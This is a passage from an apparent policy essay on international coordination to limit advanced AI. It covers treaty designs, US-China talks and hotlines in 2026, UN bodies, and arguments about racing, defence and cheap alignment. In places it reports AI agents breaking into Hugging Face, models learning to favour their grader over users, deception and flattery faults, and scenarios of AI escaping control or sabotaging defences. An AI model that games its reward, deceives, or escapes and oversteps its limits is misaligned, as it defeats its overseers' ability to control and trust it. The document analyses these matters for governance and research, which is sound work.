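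The drafters spell out the threat because they think a clear one deters better than a vague one. The promise not to retaliate is believable from a country with no illegal project to defend, but much less so from a nuclear power whose own data centres have been attacked. The council would review each attack afterwards, subject to the same two vetoes, which leaves room for abuse.

The main reward for joining is access to chips, which outsiders could not buy or own in large clusters. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters. The drafters admit that such rules have limits. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

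### A narrower agreement

Governments could attempt a much narrower agreement, which would require tests only for systems trained with more than about 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, the range suggested in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article, and restrict those that failed. Nobody would have to search for small clusters or police research. At the rates in the draft, performing 10²⁶ operations in just under four months takes about 10,000 H100 chips, which is also about the number at the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Reaching the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes only 100 chips.

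But such a line would soon be out of date. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models too, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. But algorithms are also improving, so the same ability takes fewer operations every year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A government that raises it to exempt ordinary models also exempts more dangerous ones. Ansari also points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies to report their own figures.

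The narrower design makes sense if the danger comes mainly from a few very large systems and if tests can detect it. It would make companies test the systems they build but would still let them race to build superintelligence. Someone who thinks the first failed test could come too late will want a ceiling, and a ceiling low enough to leave a margin for error would again require most of the draft's provisions.

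### One laboratory for the whole world

Another design keeps the ban everywhere except in a single international project. Finke points out that company heads say they would go more slowly if their rivals did, and that a joint project, having no rivals, could spend as long on safety as its members thought necessary. This design might also simplify inspection, because any other large training run would be illegal. Finke mainly doubts that governments would agree to it, because a successful project could become much more powerful than any one of its members, and governments rarely set out to create something like that.

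The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leading figures object for a more basic reason. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that pooling the world's experts does not change this, just as a congress of alchemists could not have turned lead into gold. It also doubts that the project's managers would keep refusing thousands of promising proposals for decades while researchers offered them a cure for cancer. The Chernobyl reactor test and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger both went ahead after three delays, and the page suggests that this may be as many delays as people can tolerate.

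Two disasters can't establish such a limit, because nobody collects the tests that managers called off a fourth time. The worry about managers is still reasonable, and it applies to any body with the power to give approval. The argument about alchemists depends on how people will learn to control superintelligence. A careful joint project is the least bad place to learn this if it requires working with ever stronger systems, but the project can wait if people can learn it from weaker systems or from theory.

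The institute's own draft takes the second view. Its possible conditions for lifting the ban include a cautious, globally monitored project, as well as years of demonstrated success in solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

### How the limits would end

Few people want to ban advanced AI for ever, so an agreement needs a way to recognise when the danger has passed. Earlier treaties are little help, because none of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed ends when a stated goal is met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

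Finke compares several kinds of condition for relaxing a limit on computing. A bad one could lift the limit while AI is still dangerous, or keep it long after AI has become safe:

| Condition for lifting the limits | How it could lift them too early | How it could keep them too long |
|---|---|---|
| All members consent, with no stated test | Governments tire of the cost and consent anyway | One member refuses after the danger has passed |
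| A fixed date | The date arrives before anyone has solved the safety problem | Members keep renewing out of habit or caution |
| Experts agree that AI is safe enough | Companies aim their research at the experts' tests and leave the danger untouched | The experts are more cautious than the governments, or ask for a proof that nobody can give |
| No serious AI accidents for some years | A good record with limited systems says little about stronger ones | Someone who wants the limits to stay causes accidents on purpose |
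| A joint world project exists | The project exists but has not made AI safe | A country whose membership is essential stays out |

Even a precise safety test can give a misleading result. Finke describes one trial in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that made the first result its condition for lifting limits would have lifted them too early.

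A fixed end date for the limits would also let developers who expect it to hold spend the last years preparing to develop AI rapidly afterwards. They could build data centres, gather data and hire staff without breaking any rules. But a government that sees no end to the limits may refuse to sign.

Finke proposes a compromise in which the limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheavals in society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would instead have unlimited duration, and the institute thinks the halt may have to last for decades.

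The two plans therefore differ most in what happens when the members disagree. Under Finke's, the limits lapse unless the members agree to keep them, while under the draft they stay unless the council agrees to lift them. Suppose only the United States and China decide, and each has a 16 percent chance of misjudging whether AI is safe, independently of the other. If AI is still dangerous, Finke's rule wrongly ends the limits 29 percent of the time, because one mistaken government is enough, and the draft's rule does so 3 percent of the time. If AI has become safe, the draft's rule wrongly keeps the limits 29 percent of the time, and Finke's does so 3 percent of the time. Someone who thinks that lifting the limits too early could be fatal, and that keeping them too long would only be expensive, has reason to prefer the draft's rule, but someone who thinks governments would never sign the draft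 has reason to prefer Finke's.

Either plan can also fail if a member leaves. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would need to be free of the agreement within that time to stay ahead. This assumes that they could neither prevent nor foresee the outsider's purchase. If they tracked chips as closely as the draft requires, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. Longer notice would also give them more time to respond to a member leaving to race.

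## What governments and companies have agreed so far

By December 2026, no government had accepted an international limit on how capable an AI system may become. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a way of warning each other about accidents. According to an American official, they had also agreed to keep a human involved in major military operations. The binding rules on AI, such as the European Union's AI Act and laws in a few American states, do not create any obligations between the United States and China.

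If a shared danger brings rivals together, governments should give up more in each agreement as they grow more worried. The important facts about each agreement are therefore what it commits them to, whether it is binding, and whether they behaved differently afterwards.

### Promises before 2026

| Where and when | What the parties agreed | Binding? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No | Some governments set up institutes to test models, and developers built much larger ones |
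| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold | No | Most published safety frameworks, with thresholds they chose themselves |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Nothing that an outsider could observe |
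| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI | No | The United States and Britain refused to sign |

The Seoul promise came closest to a limit, because keeping it might require a company not to build a profitable model. But each company could revise its own thresholds, which let it keep racing without breaking the promise. The Paris declaration put less emphasis on catastrophe than the Bletchley declaration had, and the American government still refused to sign it.

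American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations between the two countries, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recall in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. They advise the two governments to send technical experts along with senior officials next time, and to keep export controls off the agenda.

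The US and Chinese governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this remarkable, given how fast the technology was advancing and how many incidents it was causing.

### A dialogue and a hotline

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before those talks began, both countries signed a set of G20 principles on emerging technologies in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents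 affecting national security.

On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Within two days, the American and Chinese governments had nevertheless published an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

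| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, but "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
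| Hotline | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, but "for AI incidents" |

The obvious difference between the American and Chinese texts is the name. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American text does not show that the talks are about systems far more capable than people. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own version.

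The texts nearly match on everything else, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. Neither text limits AI, so a government could comply fully with the agreement while its companies trained whatever they liked. The AI item is seventh of eight in the Chinese list.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This goal is easier to share than preventing a loss of control, because both governments can go after criminals who use AI without slowing down their own laboratories.

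The hotline could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate American attack, and a prompt call could stop them from retaliating. The call would reduce the risk of war but not the risk of another escape.

The channel can work only if officials know when to use it, and Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert,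 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A government also has to be willing to call. When it reports an accident, it admits to carelessness and reveals something about how capable its models are, so it may keep quiet if it thinks the other side won't find out. The other side then has to answer, which China's defence minister refused to do in February 2023, when the American defence secretary tried to call him after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

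In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren think such arrangements can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and each get something practical from the meetings. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China suspended those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If China also sees the AI talks mainly as part of the wider relationship, it could suspend them over an unrelated dispute.

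### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without discussing what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same trip, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He therefore does not seem to have had a worldwide treaty in mind when he agreed to the guardrails.

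The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding on television. He first said that, under the agreement, people would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and a little later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions. The second is much weaker. It would allow a general to order an attack in which a thousand drones choose their own targets, because a human launched the operation, while the first would forbid this. Even the first might allow an officer to approve a hundred targets an hour without looking closely at any of them.

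In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view and mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions, which leaves unclear which version the leaders had in mind. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

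Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing. The new one seems to cover far more and is known only from an American official's recollection. Such a promise also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let AI start a war and each could break the promise without the other knowing.

Competition continued, but Bessent said it would not affect the understanding. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disagreements over chips and export controls remained after the meeting.

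### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together 40 experts to summarise the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. The pair resembles the UN's arrangement for climate change, except that climate negotiators work under a treaty they can add to, while the Global Dialogue has no treaty.

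Neither body can order a government to do anything. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), considered the UN, the European Union, the G20 and several other forums, and concluded that none had delivered substantial progress on governing AI globally. It attributed this to a lack of enforcement power and technical skill, and to governments' disagreement about how much AI matters. It argued that better summits would not help as long as the leading countries wanted different things.

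The agreements since March do not clearly prove Wilkinson and colleagues wrong. They had said that rivals could coordinate a little in narrow areas, and had recommended back channels like the Cold War's red telephones. They did not expect binding global rules until a crisis made inaction too damaging, and they wanted governments to have treaty texts ready for that moment.

One of their examples is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Five months after it, countries adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. If an accident might send harmful radiation across a border, a member has to tell other countries when and where it happened and what escaped. The convention is a binding version of the AI hotline, with a defined trigger and a list of what to report. It did not limit how many reactors anyone could build, so even a disaster on that scale quickly produced only a duty to give warning.

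AI company heads have asked the UN for more coordination. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged the Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed that governments then build systems to check whether they were all keeping their commitments, and finally a worldwide alert system. Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. On 22 September, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

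Many other countries worry more about being left out. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the Council an example of why a country might fear that limits meant to prevent misuse would leave it defenceless. When his company was fighting off OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its defenders from using them, so they turned to an open Chinese model.

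### Do they fear the same thing?

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, just as with pandemics and nuclear war. Several Chinese scientists also signed it. It did not commit the signatories to any action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it.

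Trump has mostly talked about AI as a contest. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that he told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Beijing's first response to Amodei's call for a slowdown likewise treated a warning about a shared danger as a trick by the other side. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

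Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for this. In the same essay where he asked for China's cooperation, he also asked the United States to keep its best chips from China. His proposal may make sense as a way to slow the race while staying ahead, but a rival that expects to stay behind has little reason to call the result a shared interest.

Official Chinese warnings about AI have since become much stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal seldom publishes anything that would embarrass the party's leaders, though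 the essay is not itself policy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects earlier examples, including speeches by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in January 2025 and by Xi in Shanghai in July 2026. As its title suggests, it selects encouraging statements, so it cannot show how typical they are.

Polls provide limited evidence because pollsters have seldom asked Americans and Chinese the same question about catastrophe. In a survey of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban. People who want proof of safety might also change their minds if they heard that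 China was continuing development.

For its *AI Monitor* (2024), the polling company Ipsos asked people in China and the United States whether products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, which may explain part of the gap. The question is also about everyday products, and someone can like using a chatbot and still fear superintelligence. But if the gap is real, American leaders face more public pressure to slow AI development than Chinese leaders do.

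Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News after the September summit that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters in global competition. Restraint would also require trust, as in the stag hunt. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be almost impossible, and that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. That acknowledgment would help build trust, but it alone would not make either side worried enough to hold back.

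### Is agreement catching up with the danger?

On a hopeful reading, governments are agreeing to more as they become more frightened. In May 2026 the two leaders agreed only to talk. By September they had agreed on a hotline, and by November on a rule about military decisions, at least by Bessent's account. In eight weeks, Trump went from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to agreeing on minimum guardrails.

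On a more pessimistic reading, governments have only talked more. In the three years between the Bletchley summit and the Shenzhen meeting, they moved from a declaration that AI could be catastrophic to a hotline for reporting a catastrophe. The computing power behind leading models grew 64-fold over the same period if it kept doubling every six months, the rate Ansari found. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates that China's investment in AI was set to rise by 48 percent in 2025, to $98 billion, and that private investment in the United States had reached $110 billion.

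The more pessimistic reading fits the record better so far, because none of the steps required either government to give up anything it wanted. But both readings could be true. Fear may be rising but still be too weak, or distrust between the two sides too strong, to change what anyone builds. As in the RAND example, an observer could then see growing alarm and no restraint until both sides stopped.

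More joint statements will not settle which reading is right, because governments sign them out of politeness as well as fear. Suppose an observer thinks the hopeful and gloomy readings are equally likely, and puts the chance of another statement in the coming year at 90 percent if the hopeful reading is right and 80 percent if the gloomy one is. Seeing that statement should raise the observer's confidence in the hopeful reading only from 50 to about 53 percent.

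A sacrifice by a government would be far more informative. For example, a government might stop one of its own companies from training or releasing a profitable model because it endangered the whole world, let the other government confirm this, and keep to the decision as its lead shrank. If the chance of this happening within a year is 30 percent under the hopeful reading and 3 percent under the gloomy one, seeing it should raise the observer's confidence in the hopeful reading to 91 percent. A year without it should lower that confidence only to 42 percent, because even frightened governments may need longer. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is the closest example so far, but a company made that decision, and neither government asked it to.

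A smaller sign would be a government giving up some secrecy to reduce a common danger, such as by using the hotline to report an embarrassing accident before the other side discovered it, or by letting foreign experts watch it test a model. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written definition of an AI incident would be modest progress, and harder to explain as politeness than another promise to keep humans in control.

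## Whether AI could go well without complete coordination

Somebody may be able to build a superintelligence before any government accepts a limit on how capable AI may become. The argument that this would end badly, and that only complete coordination can prevent it, has three premises:

1. Unless something stops them, some developers will build AI systems that could cause a worldwide catastrophe.
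2. One such system is enough.
3. Only restraint by every capable actor can prevent the catastrophe.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general version of this argument, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty depends on something close to it. The third premise does most of the work, because it amounts to saying that every other remedy will fail. People who favour another remedy each reject a different part of the argument:

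| Remedy | What its supporters deny |
|---|---|
| A careful leader builds superintelligence first and uses its power to keep everyone safe | That everyone has to hold back before anyone builds it |
| Societies strengthen their defences | That one dangerous system is enough |
| Researchers make alignment cheap and reliable | That developers will build dangerous systems unless something stops them |
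| Each country regulates its own developers | That the restraint has to be universal |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers each build a superintelligence. Each system has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and half of all escapes end in catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Complete coordination would reduce that chance to zero for as long as it lasted.

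### A careful leader

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first and then supervise everyone else. Katzke and Futerman quote a similar 2024 proposal from Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A careful leader with that much power could impose complete coordination by force. Supporters of this plan therefore disagree with the necessity argument mainly about timing, because they think somebody has to build superintelligence before anybody can make the others hold back.

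In the example, a leader that stopped the other nine developers would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 5 percent. But a developer in a hurry takes more risks. If hurrying tripled the chance that the leader's system escaped, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 percent if the leader stopped the others and 46 percent if it failed. If it failed and the others had all started to hurry too, the chance would be 80 percent. A leader that expects failure to end in such a race should hurry to stop the others only if it has at least a 62 percent chance of doing so in time.

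In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons for pessimism about each of these numbers. Supporters of racing often say that slower AI progress would slow safety research, because safety researchers learn most from the most powerful models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a developer moving twice as fast replaces each model in half the time. Researchers who would have had a year to study a model get six months, so they know less when they reach each new level of capability, and legislatures do not work any faster to keep up.

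They also doubt that the winner could stop everyone else. Very advanced AI might dominate today's AI without dominating a system only slightly behind it, so the winner might need an enormous lead. Rivals can shrink that lead by stealing the model. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states. Recursive self-improvement could open a large gap, but it would also make a state more likely to lose control of its superintelligence, and the state could not then use it to dominate others.

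Racing may also provoke the rival to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but they consider this inconsistent with the reasons for racing. It might not know about the project, which they think unlikely for a project of that size. Or it might think it could still win, but then the race is close and the leader cannot count on winning. A leader therefore has trouble finding a safe lead, because six months leaves little time to be careful and several years gives the rival more reason to attack.

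In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, and that racing could therefore create the rival it was meant to beat. Governments, for instance, were investing relatively little in frontier AI, and many developers still published their models. The claim that there is no race is harder to believe after September 2026, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, because laboratories that aren't racing have no need to ask one another to slow down. The argument still has some force for governments, which have not yet committed all the resources they could.

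To show how all this changes the payoffs, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the mutual race to 1 because of the added dangers, lower racing alone to 3 because the prize is doubtful, and raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own. The result is a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one-third. They warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so the one-third threshold is not an estimate. They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

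They call international coordination essential, but the measures they have in mind range from a collective ban to shared safety tests. Their argument therefore strongly supports coordination without showing that it has to be complete.

### What defence can absorb

A dangerous AI system does not have to cause a catastrophe if the world can withstand what it does. Computer security offers some encouragement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to their own systems. Even so, in the internet's early years, worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers brought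 down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect another rough period with AI, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Defences like these can fail often and still be good enough. If they stop 99 percent of attacks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred attacks will get through. If that attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers and other hospitals fix the flaw. The same failure rate would be intolerable if a single successful attack could end civilisation.

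Pandemics lie in between, because people can still respond after somebody has released a pathogen. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, advocates speeding up defensive technology in particular, in ways that do not concentrate power. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042. Sewage monitoring catches new diseases early, filters clean indoor air, and pocket testers warn people when the virus is nearby. About 60 percent of people wear masks when warned and stay at home if they test positive, and the disease dies out within two months.

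The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and air filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then prevent two-thirds of the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks, even if the other 40 percent do nothing. Defence therefore has a great advantage over a ban on dangerous AI, which can fail because of one cheat. But the filters and testers have to be in place before the attack, and AI that can help design a pathogen may arrive long before 2042. Kapoor and Narayanan would start with measures that work now, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

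A country can also defend itself against a rival's AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it avoids disaster whoever is ahead. It would neither try to win the race nor restrict the pace of AI. Their inspiration is the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a surprise attack made it less urgent to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

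Resilience could also make it easier to hold back from racing. In the RAND race example, if better defences raised the loser's payoff from 2 to 6, the shared harm needed to remove the temptation to race would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Another RAND paper, from July 2026, suggests that resilience could even provide a strategic advantage. Neither effect helps much if the disaster is a loss of control that harms winner and loser alike.

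Buterin thinks defence could help even against a hostile superintelligence. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI kills everyone with engineered disease. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that a world with the technology to do this would also have far better medicine, since the scenario itself includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. A commenter in the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replied that AI systems would be designing the defences too. If those systems were on the attacker's side, they could leave out a crucial defence or build a poor one. Having many AI companies might not prevent this, because they train their models with similar methods and data.

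The disagreement is partly about whether such a system is likely. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research could show the true risk is zero, much as better measurements showed that an asteroid given a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth would miss. They expect an AI system that misreads its instructions to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years.

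The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because OpenAI's agents got in even though nobody had trusted them with an important job there. But Hugging Face used an open model to fight them off, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think defence should work. Defenders can probably absorb attacks from systems about that strong. Nobody knows whether they could absorb an attack from a system much cleverer than they are, and they might get only one chance to find out.

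Defence can also hinder coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models so that defenders everywhere can use them, could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government therefore cannot simply adopt every protective measure at once. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue the measures that carry this risk cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model after its release.

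Buterin would turn to a form of coordination if milder rules seemed too weak. He would equip industrial AI chips to run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. No country could exempt its own army, because the same signatures would authorise every chip. He sees this only as a way to gain time for defence, since he expects laptops to be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

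### If alignment turns out to be easy

If making AI safe were cheap, nobody would have to force developers to do it, because a system that ignores its owner's wishes is a bad product and may endanger the owner. Suppose a developer would lose 50 units if it lost control of its system, and a safety method cuts the chance of that from 10 to 1 percent. The method is worth 4.5 units to the developer whatever its rivals do. If it costs less than that, every developer who sees the danger the same way will adopt it without needing trust, inspectors or a treaty.

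*Teaching Claude Why* (2026) gives some support to this hope. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of its Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, which is very different from giving advice. Training on examples that resembled the test also raised its score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. The advice training therefore seems to teach a model more than how to pass one test.

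AI may also make safety research easier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Other results are less encouraging. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or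 developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. A developer that trains a model this way could see its test scores improve without the model becoming any more likely to do what its users want.

Automated researchers may not solve this problem either. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. AI can apparently reduce a fault that people can measure, but it is much worse at judging which research is worth doing.

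These findings are compatible if the alignment faults that people can see are becoming easier to fix. Companies have a commercial reason to fix these faults because customers complain about them. They have less reason to look for a fault that would appear only in a far more capable system, and such a fault would be harder to find in a model that has learned to please its graders. Self-interest could therefore produce well-behaved products without making a superintelligence safe.

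Even perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four, including someone using an obedient AGI to seize power, a preventive war and a cascade of smaller disruptions. People could also gradually hand control to AI, because those who kept making decisions themselves would lose out to competitors who let AI make them. On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is advertising or trying to steal passwords. A terrorist with a private copy of a model would be unlikely to keep it harmless, even if doing so were easy.

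Making AI safe by technical means may itself depend on restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as it stays within the range of capability that developers know how to handle. Tests can warn developers that the next model would fall outside that range, but the warning helps only if they are able to stop and wait for safety research to catch up. They could do without coordination only if safety research always kept ahead of capability, or if the leading developer was far enough ahead to wait.

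### What national laws can reach

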